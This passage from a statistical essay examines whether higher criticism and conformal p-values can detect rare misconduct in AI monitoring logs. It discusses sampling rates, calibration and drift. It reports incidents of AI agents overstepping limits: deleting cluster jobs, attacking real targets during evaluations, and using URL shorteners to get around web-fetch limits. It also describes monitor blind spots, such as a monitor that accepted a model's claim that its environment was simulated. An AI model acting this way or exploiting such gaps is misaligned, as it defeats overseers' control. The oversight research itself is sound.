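An audit team can calculate the power for its own log size instead of relying on the boundary. *Distributions and Statistical Power of Optimal Signal-Detection Methods In Finite Cases* (2017) gives a method for higher criticism, Berk–Jones and related tests that works for any continuous distributions of innocent and anomalous scores, provided the scores are independent. The team could also estimate the power by simulation. Either way, it has to guess the distribution of the anomalous scores.

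### Other score distributions

So far every anomalous transcript has had the same signal strength, and the scores have followed normal curves. A real log might contain both blatant and subtle misconduct, which would spread out the anomalous scores. Cai and colleagues gave them their own standard deviation σ. When σ² is below 2, the boundary for β up to 1 − σ²/4 becomes

r = (2 − σ²)(β − 1/2)

In all other cases it is (1 − σ√(1 − β))², or zero if the expression inside the square is negative. For 100 anomalous transcripts in a million, the average shift needed is:

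| Standard deviation of anomalous scores | Detection boundary |
|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.63 |
| 1.00 | 2.15 |
| 1.41 | 0.96 |
| 1.73 | 0 |

Greater spread makes anomalies easier to detect because it puts more of them far above the innocent scores. In the last row, the anomalous transcripts are no more suspicious on average than innocent ones, and they reach the boundary only because their scores are more spread out. A version of higher criticism that tests for both unusually low and unusually high scores also reaches this boundary.

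*Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the result to many other patterns of signal strength. If each anomaly's strength is √(2 r log N) times a random factor with an upper limit, the boundary depends only on that limit, so the group's detectability depends on its strongest anomalies, at least in very large logs. Variation in strength also helps the highest-score test. *Optimality of the max test for detecting sparse signals* (2020) covers signals with Gaussian or heavier tails, and in its simulations that test had about as much power as higher criticism whenever β was above 1/2. Higher criticism therefore has the clearest advantage when there are several hundred anomalies of similar strength.

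The boundary also depends on the tails of the innocent scores. Donoho and Jin studied the Laplace distribution, whose tails fall off exponentially, more slowly than the normal curve's. Innocent transcripts then get high scores more often, and the best threshold moves from 2μ back to μ. For 100 anomalies in a million, the boundary rises from 2.15 to about 3.3 standard deviations. Higher criticism still works down to that boundary, but the highest-score test needs about 6.5 standard deviations.

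With even heavier tails, higher criticism is no longer optimal. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) examines power-law distributions, in which the probability of a score above t falls roughly as t^(−a). Many normal transcripts score far higher than the anomalous ones, and any test that counts everything above a threshold includes them. A scan test can leave them out by counting the scores between two limits and trying many pairs of limits. An audit team could do the same with p-values, for instance by checking whether unusually many fall between 0.001 and 0.002.

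In this model, the signal strength grows like N^(r/(a+1)). The scan test can detect anomalies when r exceeds 2β − 1, but even the best possible threshold requires r to exceed (1 + 1/a)(2β − 1). When a = 1 (the very heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution), detecting 100 anomalies in a million requires a shift of about 10 units with the scan test and about 100 with higher criticism, ignoring constant factors.

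Arias-Castro and Ying checked this on simulated samples of 30,000 scores, repeating each setting 200 times. The scan tests had more power when the tails were very heavy, while higher criticism and Berk–Jones did better when the tails were lighter. All the tests needed stronger signals than the theory predicted. The scan tests are also slow because their computing time grows with the square of N, and a log of a million scores contains about 500 billion pairs of limits.

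A two-line transcript may also give a monitor less evidence than a long agent run. *Thresholding the higher criticism test statistics for optimality in a heterogeneous setting* (2023) studies a similar problem in comparisons of two large frequency tables, where cells with larger counts can reveal smaller differences. Higher criticism was optimal in that setting only after cells with low counts were excluded. If the same holds for audit logs, a team might gain power by excluding very short transcripts before running the test, but it would miss any anomalies in them.

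All these limits apply to the scores, and the transcripts may contain more evidence. Kotekal points out that reducing complex data to one number per item can lose information, so the boundary calculated from those numbers may not be the true one. Anomalies that no test can detect from one monitor's scores may be detectable from a better monitor's scores, or from several features of each transcript considered together.

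## What do monitoring logs and red-team logs contain?

The power calculations so far assume that the log holds a score for every transcript. But AI companies often monitor only part of their traffic, and people read very few of the transcripts that a monitor flags. OpenAI and Anthropic have published figures on this.

### From traffic to a human reviewer

In March 2026, OpenAI reported on five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because of deliberate red-teaming. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. OpenAI says the monitor read everything the agent saw and did, including its reasoning, and missed less than 0.1% of the traffic.

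Even if "tens of millions" means only ten million, no more than about one run in 10,000 triggered an alert. Higher criticism would also need the scores of the runs that didn't trigger one, because weak evidence would be found there. If a log kept only a severity level for each run, higher criticism would have only a few thresholds to try.

Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 had more stages. According to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, a monitor built on Claude Opus 4.5 checked at least 10% of the code edits and shell commands that the company's coding agent carried out for more than 90% of employees. The monitor produced about 10,000 positives a week. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then removed common kinds of false positive and summarised the remaining transcripts. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

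Suppose innocent work reliably produces 10,000 positives a week, and one week there are 10,300. If the transcripts are independent, that is three standard deviations above the usual count. But 20 transcripts drawn at random from that week's positives would include, on average, only 0.6 of the extra 300. A researcher would presumably choose the most suspicious transcripts instead, but that would not help if the extra ones looked ordinary.

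This way of sampling also favours long runs, because the monitor reads the whole run whenever it checks one action. If each action had a 10% chance of being checked, the monitor would read 88% of runs with 20 actions but only 19% of runs with two.

By August 2026, Anthropic was using two monitors at several sampling rates. An appendix to its *Risk Report* (2026) for that month describes the monitors, and a commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists the rates. In the table below, a scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent, a prompt is the text the model receives, and a completion is the text it produces.

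| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | Completion only | 100% |
| Other completions with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
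| Everything else | Prompt and completion | 0.02%, applied inconsistently |

A monitor that reads only the completion may see a command that deletes a folder but not whether the user asked for it. The monitor that reads both the prompt and the completion processes about half of the text from agent scaffolds. A second stage then removes false positives, and about 50 runs a week reach researchers.

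According to the commentary, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" all occurred in traffic sampled at 0.2%.

### What subsampling costs

If an audit team keeps a random fraction f of a log, it keeps about the same fraction of the anomalous transcripts. Chance variation in the innocent count falls more slowly, in proportion to √f, so any surplus becomes harder to see. For a log of N transcripts with K anomalous ones, the first part of the detection boundary becomes

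μ² = 2 log(√N / K) + log(1/f)

A 5% sample therefore raises the square of the required signal strength by log 20, or about 3.0. When few anomalies remain in the sample, the second part of the boundary applies instead.

The table starts from a log of a million transcripts, of which 1,000 are anomalous. The last column estimates the strength needed for a roughly even chance of an alarm at a 1% false alarm rate.

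| Sampling rate | Transcripts kept | Anomalous, on average | Detection boundary | Strength for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 1.9 |
| 25% | 250,000 | 250 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 50,000 | 50 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| 0.2% | 2,000 | 2 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 0.02% | 200 | 0.2 | – | – |

For the first three rows, the last column gives the strength at which the expected surplus reaches an HC+ score of 4. Two anomalous transcripts are too few to produce that score, so the figure for the 0.2% sample comes from a Bonferroni check. About 82% of the time, the 0.02% sample contains no anomalous transcripts for any test to detect.

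*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how strong real signals are. After each of its responses, Claude assesses whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request. It also records the type of harm, a priority score for human review, whether it refused, and a one-sentence reason. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

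If the scores followed the normal curves of the rare/weak model, a 1% false-positive rate would put the threshold at 2.33 standard deviations. For 78% of harmful conversations to exceed it, their average score would have to be 0.77 above the threshold, or about 3.1. The same calculation gives 3.9 for the high-priority conversations. A signal of 3.1 would probably be detectable in the 5% sample but not in the 0.2% sample. These estimates are likely to be optimistic for subtle problems, because they are based only on conversations that another classifier had already recognised. The method is also meant for finding misuse by users, and an agent's own misconduct may be harder to find.

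If the problem continues at a steady rate, a team can make up for a low sampling rate by pooling weeks. Twenty-five weeks of 0.2% samples contain as many transcripts, and as many anomalies, as one week sampled at 5%.

### Transcripts missing from the log

Random sampling is equally likely to leave out innocent and anomalous transcripts, but other gaps in the logs may be less even. The commentary on the August report describes an Anthropic employee whose AI use was outside both logging and automated monitoring. The employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Old instructions caused the agent to start sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People noticed only because the jobs were gone. Anthropic thinks the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

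A larger gap affected contractors who supplied human feedback. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people exchanged some 133 million messages with models whose biological-weapons filters were off. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording flags, so a test of the flag counts would have missed any suspicious traffic.

Anthropic could still investigate because it had kept transcripts. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over them, and the model marked 1,197 as high risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the 1,197 came from red-teaming, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in those 62.

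### A search through 481 million transcripts

In July 2026, Anthropic began checking whether its models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure two days earlier. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth.

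The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude for review. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The four incidents comprised seven runs, all in evaluations built by one partner. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In one incident, the model attacked the same target in four runs of the same evaluation.

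The smaller of the two searches makes a weaker signal detectable, but its transcripts did not include the fourth incident. With six anomalous runs among 141,000, the detection boundary is about 3.0 standard deviations, while with seven among 481 million it is about 4.4. Both figures treat the runs as independent, which is optimistic because four of them were attempts at one task.

Higher criticism would have added little here, because a reader could recognise each incident as serious on its own. The minor cases in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) are closer to the problem the method addresses. In some of them, Claude used URL-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. One such request might look like ordinary troubleshooting, but if the monitor scored each one slightly higher than usual, a few hundred could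 produce a measurable excess of elevated scores.

The investigation also found a weakness in monitoring that later statistical tests cannot correct. Anthropic tried its new offline monitors on the three main incidents, and they would have missed the one in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The model's reasoning, which the monitor read, repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, and the monitor treated this description as true.

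### What the disclosures leave unmeasured

Companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, transcripts constructed to contain harmful actions. GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot judge from the published results how well the whole process works. Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks, but not how many pass the later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, which is weak evidence if employees notice only obvious misconduct.

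The February report illustrates the first problem. Anthropic's monitor caught 91% of 187 synthetic attacks, all 37 attacks supplied by the UK AI Security Institute, 98% of another 46, and all five made by editing real transcripts. Catching five out of five is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 55%. The tests also left out the Sonnet filter that came next. The changelog of Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, clarifies that red-teaming covered only one key component of the monitoring system.

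Losses compound at each later stage. Suppose the monitor catches 91% of attacks, the filter keeps half of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of the transcripts they receive. Then only 36% of monitored attacks lead to a response. If the company monitors a quarter of the traffic, only 9% of all attacks do.

Reviewers can make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that people sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. That happened in a different review process, but reviewers of agent transcripts also see many false positives.

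GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures: the share of traffic they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection. It adds that the second and third figures are informative only if the synthetic attacks resemble real ones.

The August sampling rates partly provide the first figure. As for delay, one of Anthropic's incidents took place in April and went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar. The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic identified it in August.

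Outside reviewers have had limited access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic has since signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts for an investigation of the four incidents. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes public measures of how well a company can oversee its agents.

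None of GovAI's figures gives the distribution of scores below the flagging threshold, so an outsider could not calculate the power of higher criticism from them.

### How red-team logs differ

Anomalies are often common in a red-team log because the testers set out to produce them. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute ran one cyber challenge 122 times on several models, with normal safeguards removed and internet access switched on. According to the commentary on the August report, the model acted autonomously against real targets in ten of the runs. At a rate of 8%, a simple count is enough, and a test designed for very rare anomalies adds little.

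The 122 runs also shared the same challenge. Evaluators routinely repeat a test hundreds or thousands of times. A human tester who wants an agent to reveal a password might reword one request forty times. Automated tools can do this on a larger scale by having a language model rewrite a few seed prompts. A log of 10,000 attempts may therefore contain only a few dozen distinct ideas.

Some experiments produce even closer copies. To investigate its incidents, Anthropic restarted models from selected points in the original transcripts and changed the evidence it gave them. Each new transcript repeats the original up to the restart, apart from any edits.

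Collections of known misbehaviour don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. METR (2025) built the MALT dataset partly from natural cases, including 103 in which a model tried to bypass or ignore a task's constraints. Researchers found the natural cases through human labelling, keyword searches and investigations of odd scores, and added others by prompting models to misbehave. The dataset is useful for testing a monitor, but its proportions depend on how METR searched and what it added.

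The audit team also has to decide what "anomalous" means in a red-team log. If a tester asks for something harmful and the model refuses, the model has behaved well, but a monitor that reads both sides may still give the transcript a high score because the request is suspicious. Zhang and colleagues deal with this by recording refusals separately. A monitor prompt described in Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* includes a step that separates the agent's part from the user's.

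Red-team transcripts can also cause false alarms in ordinary audit logs. They accounted for many of OpenAI's moderate alerts and about 95% of the transcripts that Anthropic's contractor review flagged. If testers do not label their work, a week with a large red-team exercise will show a surplus of suspicious transcripts, and higher criticism will raise an alarm about activity by the company's own staff.

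### Sources of shared variation

Ordinary logs also contain related transcripts, though usually in smaller groups. The table lists the main reasons scores may rise and fall together, which would break the independence assumption.

| Source | What the transcripts have in common | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Account | One person's habits, files and requests | A tester who rewords one request forty times |
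| Template | Fixed wording in the prompt | A scaffold that begins every run with the same instructions |
| Task | The same obstacles and targets | The four runs that attacked one target |
| Model version | The same behavioural tendencies | Severe harm in about 80% of simulated runs by Claude Mythos 5, against 30% for two newer models |
| Monitor version | The same scoring rules and blind spots | A change to one line of the monitor's prompt |
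| Date | The same outages, launches and settings | A configuration error that affects every run until someone fixes it |

A monitor can change while its underlying model stays the same, because its prompt can be edited. Apollo Research describes a monitor prompt of about 281 lines that contains a severity scale from 1 to 10, a worked example, and lists of mitigating and aggravating factors. An edit to any of these could shift the scores of every later transcript.

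The sources also overlap. When one run starts twenty sub-agents, the log may gain twenty transcripts with the same account, task and date. With self-assessment, the model that holds the conversation also scores it, so a new release changes the model and the monitor on the same day. If scores then rise, the team may not be able to tell from the log alone whether the new model behaves worse or judges itself more strictly. They could find out by having the old model score a sample of the new transcripts, provided the log records which versions produced each score.

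## Can a monitor's score be turned into a valid p-value?

Higher criticism needs p-values, but monitors produce scores. The monitor's prompt defines the scale, so we can't tell from a score of 7 out of 10 whether one innocent transcript in twenty scores that high or one in two thousand. The score therefore doesn't imply a p-value of 0.3 or a 70% chance that the transcript is anomalous.

The share of harmless responses that a monitor flags can change a lot after a small change to its prompt. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 22 language models as monitors on 1,505 examples of misbehaviour, each paired with a harmless response to the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 36% of the harmless responses when the prompt asked only for a verdict, and 58% when it also asked for quoted evidence. The share also varied by task. With the shorter prompt, the same model flagged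 18% of harmless responses in tests of sycophancy and bias but 55% in tests of specification gaming, where a model exploits a loophole in its task. For Qwen3-14B, asking for evidence slightly lowered the share, from 39% to 36%, so no single correction would suit every monitor.

Retraining can shift a monitor's error rates further. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small open model on examples of sycophancy. The model then missed little misbehaviour but flagged between 64% and 93% of harmless responses, depending on the category. Many of these responses answered requests designed to provoke misbehaviour, so a monitor would probably flag far less of a company's ordinary traffic. Still, a team that changes its monitor's prompt or model has to calibrate it again. The verdicts in this benchmark were also only yes or no, so higher criticism would have a single threshold instead of a range to scan.

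### Ranking against innocent transcripts

The p-value of 0.03 worked out earlier from 999 calibration transcripts is what statisticians call a conformal p-value. With n calibration transcripts, the general formula is

p = (1 + number of calibration transcripts that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

If a new innocent transcript comes from the same source as the n calibration transcripts, it is equally likely to take any rank when all n + 1 are sorted by score, so it lands in the top k with probability k/(n + 1). This holds for any shape of score distribution, so the method works even if nobody understands how the monitor produces its scores. The p-value is (1 + the number of calibration transcripts that score at least as high)/(n + 1). Without the 1 in the numerator, a transcript that outscored the whole calibration set would get a p-value of zero and an infinite higher criticism score.

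The argument requires exchangeability, which means that chance alone determines which innocent transcripts end up in the calibration set and which in the log. The team must also finalize the monitor before scoring the calibration set. If engineers edit the prompt until it stops flagging certain innocent transcripts, they can't use those transcripts for calibration, because new innocent transcripts will tend to score higher.

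### The smallest possible p-value

With n calibration transcripts, no conformal p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 999, the minimum is 0.001, and in a log of 10,000 about ten benign transcripts will reach it by chance. An anomalous transcript can't get a lower p-value than these, however extreme its score. In the earlier example, five strong anomalies in a log of 10,000 produced an average score of 3.9 at a threshold of 0.0001 but only 1.5 at 0.001, so this calibration set would hide them. Scanning thresholds down to 1/N, where N is the number of transcripts in the log, requires about N calibration transcripts. A Bonferroni check at the 5% level requires 20 times as many, or 20 million for a log of a million.

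*Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows how abruptly this limit can take effect, using an example with 1,000 test items, 1,000 calibration items and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure set to a 10% false discovery rate. If ten anomalies outscore every calibration item, the procedure always finds them. If only five do, its power is 3.1%, and a better detector could not raise it.

They also warn against judging a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random innocent item. Detectors with equal AUROC differed in power by tens of percentage points, because power depended on how many anomalies scored above nearly all the innocent items. Monitors with the same headline accuracy could differ in power in the same way.

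Coarse scores cause ties. Suppose 2% of innocent transcripts get a grade of 7 or more and 0.5% get 8 or more. Every transcript graded 7 then has a p-value of about 0.02, and no p-value falls between 0.005 and 0.02. Only 0.5% of innocent transcripts have a p-value of 0.01 or less, instead of the 1% expected from uniform p-values, so coarse scores lead to fewer alarms. The team could break ties at random, which makes the p-values uniform again but adds no information about which transcripts graded 7 deserved a higher grade.

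### How accurate do the p-values have to be?

The difference between a p-value of 0.001 and one of 0.0015 hardly matters for a single transcript, but it matters a great deal in a large log. Of a million innocent transcripts with exact p-values, about 1,000 will have a p-value of 0.001 or less, with a standard deviation of about 31.6. If the true rate is 0.0015, there will be about 1,500. The score at this threshold is then 500/31.6, or about 15.8, even with no anomaly in the log, while the critical value of HC+ at the 1% level is only about 4.

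The same calculation works for any threshold α. If the true rate is too high by a relative error δ (0.5 in this example), the false surplus is Nαδ transcripts. Chance variation is about √(Nα) for small α, so miscalibration adds

δ × √(Nα)

to the score. To keep this below 1, the relative error must be smaller than 1/√(Nα).

| Threshold | Largest relative error, log of 10,000 | Largest relative error, log of a million |
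|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.5% | 0.45% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | 32% | 3.2% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 10% |

P-values need the greatest relative accuracy at large thresholds, where the count of innocent transcripts is large and its chance variation is proportionally small. This is true even though the tail probabilities needed at small thresholds are hard to estimate. In a log of a million transcripts, if 50.2% of innocent transcripts have p-values of 0.5 or less instead of 50%, the Higher Criticism score at that threshold averages 4. This is a good reason to stop the scan well below 1/2.

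Even the 3.2% in the table is hard to meet. If innocent scores follow the normal curve, raising them all by 0.12 standard deviations increases a rate of 0.001 to 0.0015.

### Errors in the calibration set

A team rarely knows that every calibration transcript is free of anomalies. According to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), anomalies in the reference data often make conformal p-values too large, because a good detector gives those anomalies high scores and new items then rank lower. The larger p-values reduce both false alarms and power. An audit can lose all its power if the team calibrates on last month's log and the same problem was already present at the same rate. Both logs then have the same surplus of high scores, so the test can detect the problem only if it has become worse.

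Anomalies in the calibration set that the monitor scores low have a smaller effect, in the opposite direction. If they make up 1% of the set, they dilute the innocent transcripts and make small p-values about 1% too small. In a log of a million transcripts, that adds only 0.3 to the higher criticism score at the 0.001 threshold.

Cleaning the calibration set carelessly is more dangerous. Suppose reviewers delete 30 of the 100 highest-scoring transcripts in a set of 100,000, to be safe, because they look odd, but all 30 are innocent. A score that one innocent transcript in 1,000 reaches then gets a p-value of about 0.0007 instead of 0.001. Reviewers who clean the set should apply the same standard to low-scoring transcripts, or at least delete only those they can show to be anomalous.

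### Drift

A change in the mix of tasks is enough to make even a clean calibration set out of date, as in the earlier example of agents that moved on to longer coding tasks. Suppose 0.05% of short tasks and 0.3% of long coding tasks score above some level. In spring, long tasks make up 20% of the work, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 0.0005 + 0.2 × 0.003 = 0.001. By autumn they make up 40%, and the rate rises to 0.6 × 0.0005 + 0.4 × 0.003 = 0.0015, which alone produces the score of 15.8.

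To correct for changes in the mix, Hennhöfer and Preisach discuss weighting each calibration item by how much more or less common its type has become. Here each long task would get a weight of 2 and each short one a weight of 0.75, which corrects the calibrated rate to 0.0015. But the team has to estimate the weights, and errors in them carry over into the p-values. For a log of a million, the weights would have to be right to within a few per cent. A few heavily weighted transcripts may also determine the smallest p-values, which reduces power. Weighting by task type doesn't help if the monitor has changed, or if agents now handle long tasks differently.

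A recent calibration set reduces drift but is usually smaller, and size has its own effect on accuracy.

### One calibration set for the whole log

A calibration set is a sample, so by chance it may contain too few or too many high-scoring transcripts. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes the size of this effect. With n calibration items and a nominal threshold α, the actual false-positive rate varies between calibration sets with a relative spread of about 1/√(nα). With 1,600 calibration items and a threshold of 0.01, the spread is 25%, and about 3% of calibration sets would give an actual rate above 0.015. The tolerance derived above was 1/√(Nα), so a calibration set the size of the log adds as much error as the log's own chance variation.

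The error affects every transcript at once. If the calibration set has too few high scores, all the small p-values in the log are too small. The p-values are therefore dependent even when the transcripts are unrelated. *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores* (2023) describes this dependence with an urn that holds n + 1 balls, each of a different colour, one for every possible p-value. Each ball drawn goes back into the urn with another of the same colour. Later draws therefore favour colours that have already come up, so p-values tend to cluster at the same values.

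Bates and colleagues proved that any two innocent test items have p-values with a correlation of exactly 1/(n + 2). With 10,000 calibration transcripts this is about 0.0001, which looks negligible. But the correlation applies to every pair, and a log of 30,000 has about 450 million pairs. The variance of a sum over the log grows by the factor

1 + (N − 1)/(n + 2)

which is about 4 here, so the standard deviation doubles.

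Fisher's method, which adds up −2 ln p, is one such sum. Bates and colleagues showed that in large samples, when the test set is three times the size of the calibration set, a Fisher test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% rejects 20.5% of the time on clean data. The 5% critical value is 1.645 assumed standard deviations above the mean, but the true standard deviation is twice the assumed one. The critical value is therefore only 0.82 true standard deviations above the mean, and a normal variable exceeds that 20.5% of the time. As the test set grows relative to the calibration set, the rate approaches 50%.

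Those rates are averages over many possible calibration sets, but an audit team has only one. For the worst tenth of calibration sets, the same test rejects clean data at least 71.7% of the time. A team that reused such a set every week would get false alarms in most weeks, and might take the repeated alarms as evidence of a real anomaly.

Fisher's method has a simple correction. In the three-to-one case, the team adds 2N to the sum and halves the result, which keeps the average at 2N and reduces the spread to what the usual critical value assumes. This restores the 5% false-alarm rate on average over calibration sets, but the rate for an individual set can still be higher. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure keeps its average guarantee without a correction because that guarantee holds under this kind of positive dependence.

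### Protection against an unlucky set

Bates and colleagues also constructed "calibration-conditional" p-values, which protect a team with a single calibration set. The team chooses a confidence level, such as 90%. Then, for at least 90% of possible calibration sets, the probability that an innocent transcript gets a p-value of t or less is at most t, for every t at once.

The construction works because, when the nominal threshold is i/(n + 1), the true rate for innocent items behaves like the i-th smallest of n uniform random numbers. The team can therefore compute, by formula or simulation, an upper limit for each of the n sorted numbers so that all of them stay within their limits in 90% of cases. It then replaces each conformal p-value with the corresponding limit. For n = 1,000, a p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

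Larger p-values mean less power. On benchmark data, with a 20% limit on false discoveries, Bates and colleagues found the following shares of outliers with each kind of p-value:

| Data | Ordinary conformal | Calibration-conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Shuttle sensor readings | 98% | 98% |
| Credit card fraud | 68% | 61% |
| Handwritten digits | 42% | 10% |
| Mammography | 18% | 6% |

The loss was small where outliers were easy to detect and large where they were not. Higher criticism is meant for anomalies that are hard to detect, so an audit team should expect a large loss.

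### What carries over to higher criticism

The result of Bates and colleagues covers any sum of a well-behaved function of the p-values, and a count at one fixed threshold is such a sum. Tukey's original test therefore suffers exactly as Fisher's does, with a 5% test rejecting 20.5% of clean logs when the log is three times the size of the calibration set. Higher criticism takes the maximum over many thresholds, so the 20.5% figure does not apply to it. The inflated variance does, at every threshold it scans:

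| Calibration transcripts per log transcript | Standard deviation of each score on a clean log |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 1.41 |
| 1/3 | 2.00 |
| 1/10 | 3.32 |
| 1/100 | 10.05 |

The usual critical values assume a standard deviation of 1. When a log of a million transcripts is calibrated on 10,000, a higher criticism score of 10 is ordinary. Extending the log does not help, because the calibration error stays the same while the log's chance variation shrinks.

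*Collective Outlier Detection and Enumeration with Conformalized Closed Testing* (2023) points out that bounds on false discoveries derived from higher criticism assume independent p-values, which conformal ones are not. Song, Jin and Candès (2026), in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*, found a way around this. The dependence comes entirely from ranking against a shared set, so its exact form is known and a computer can reproduce it. They use the method to limit the share of false discoveries at every threshold at once, but the same simulation gives a critical value for the test:

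1. Draw n + N uniform random numbers, and treat the first n as calibration scores and the rest as a clean log.
2. Compute the conformal p-values and the higher criticism statistic.
3. Repeat this 999 times and take the tenth-largest result as the critical value at the 1% level.

With 999 repetitions, the false alarm rate lies between 0.9% and 1%, at any log size. Song and colleagues also ran a truncated version that excludes p-values below 0.01 and above 0.99, because the extreme ends of the scan otherwise raise the critical value for everything in between. The 0.01 cutoff suited their example, which had 100 calibration items and 100 test items, but a large log would need a much smaller cutoff to keep the test's power against rare anomalies.

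Calibration-conditional p-values are the other option. Once the calibration set is fixed, the p-values of unrelated transcripts are independent, so the ordinary critical values apply. The total false alarm rate is then at most the nominal rate plus the share of calibration sets that the guarantee doesn't cover.

Either way, a small calibration set reduces power. With a log of 10,000 transcripts, a calibration set of 1,000 and a threshold near 0.025, a surplus of about 62 transcripts would give a score of 4 if the team knew the innocent distribution exactly. With calibration-conditional p-values, the expected count used in higher criticism is 377 at a point where there are about 250 innocent transcripts, so the first 127 extra ones only bring the score up to zero, and it takes about 200 to reach 4. With simulated critical values, the standard deviation of the count rises from about 16 to 52,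 so a surplus of four standard deviations is also about 200 transcripts.

Simulation does not relax the other conditions. Song and colleagues assume exchangeability and no ties, and they leave drift between calibration and test data to future work. The team can handle ties by pooling the actual scores from the calibration set and the log, repeatedly shuffling which ones count as calibration, and recomputing the statistic each time. If the log is clean and exchangeable with the calibration set, the real value should look like one of the shuffled ones. There is no such simple remedy for drift or for correlation between transcripts, since a cluster of similar runs breaks exchangeability too.

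### Logs that keep only flagged transcripts

Some logs contain only the transcripts that a monitor flagged. If the monitor flags 1% of innocent transcripts, every p-value in such a log is 0.01 or less, and a naive test would raise an alarm every time. With 100 flagged transcripts, all innocent, the Higher Criticism score at a p-value of 0.01 would be about 99.

The p-values of flagged innocent transcripts are spread evenly between 0 and 0.01. Dividing each by 0.01 spreads them evenly between 0 and 1 again. Higher criticism can then test whether the flagged transcripts have more small p-values than chance would produce. The team can get the same result by ranking each flagged transcript only against the calibration transcripts that the monitor also flagged. If a second model removes false positives before anything enters the log, the calibration transcripts must pass through that model as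 well.

Keeping only the small p-values loses some evidence. The invented log of 10,000 from earlier had 125 p-values at or below 0.01 and 24 at or below 0.001. If only the 125 are kept and each is divided by 0.01, 24 of them are at or below 0.1, compared with 12.5 expected by chance. The score there is 3.4, down from 4.4 at the same point in the full log. A score of 3.4 passes the HC+ critical value at the 5% level but not at the 1% level, so the evidence goes from strong to marginal.

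Without the total number of transcripts scored, an auditor can't tell whether there are more flags than expected. The full log had 125 flags, compared with the 100 expected from innocent work, but that 100 was calculated from the 10,000 transcripts the monitor had scored. If the monitor had scored 12,500, the expected number would be 125. A company can prevent this problem by recording the total. With the total and the flagged p-values, an auditor can compute every higher criticism score up to the flagging threshold, just as if the log were complete.

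### Estimating the null from the data

When a calibration set is missing or out of date, a team might try to estimate the distribution of innocent scores from the log under test. If anomalies are rare, they hardly affect the overall distribution. In a log of a million entries, a thousand anomalies shifted by two standard deviations raise the average score by only 0.002 standard deviations.

Bradley Efron proposed this approach for gene studies, where test scores often don't follow the theoretical distribution. He called the fitted distribution an empirical null. In the simplest version, the analyst subtracts the average of all the scores, divides by their standard deviation and reads the p-values off the normal curve. For an audit log, this would remove any drift that raised or stretched all the scores together. It would also hide a widespread problem, because anomalies in a large share of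 the transcripts would become part of the null.

Standardising the scores does not correct the shape of their distribution. Suppose innocent scores follow the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal. After standardisation they have the right mean and standard deviation, but 0.63% of them still get a normal p-value of 0.001 or less. In a clean log of only 10,000 entries, the Higher Criticism score at that threshold would be about 17.

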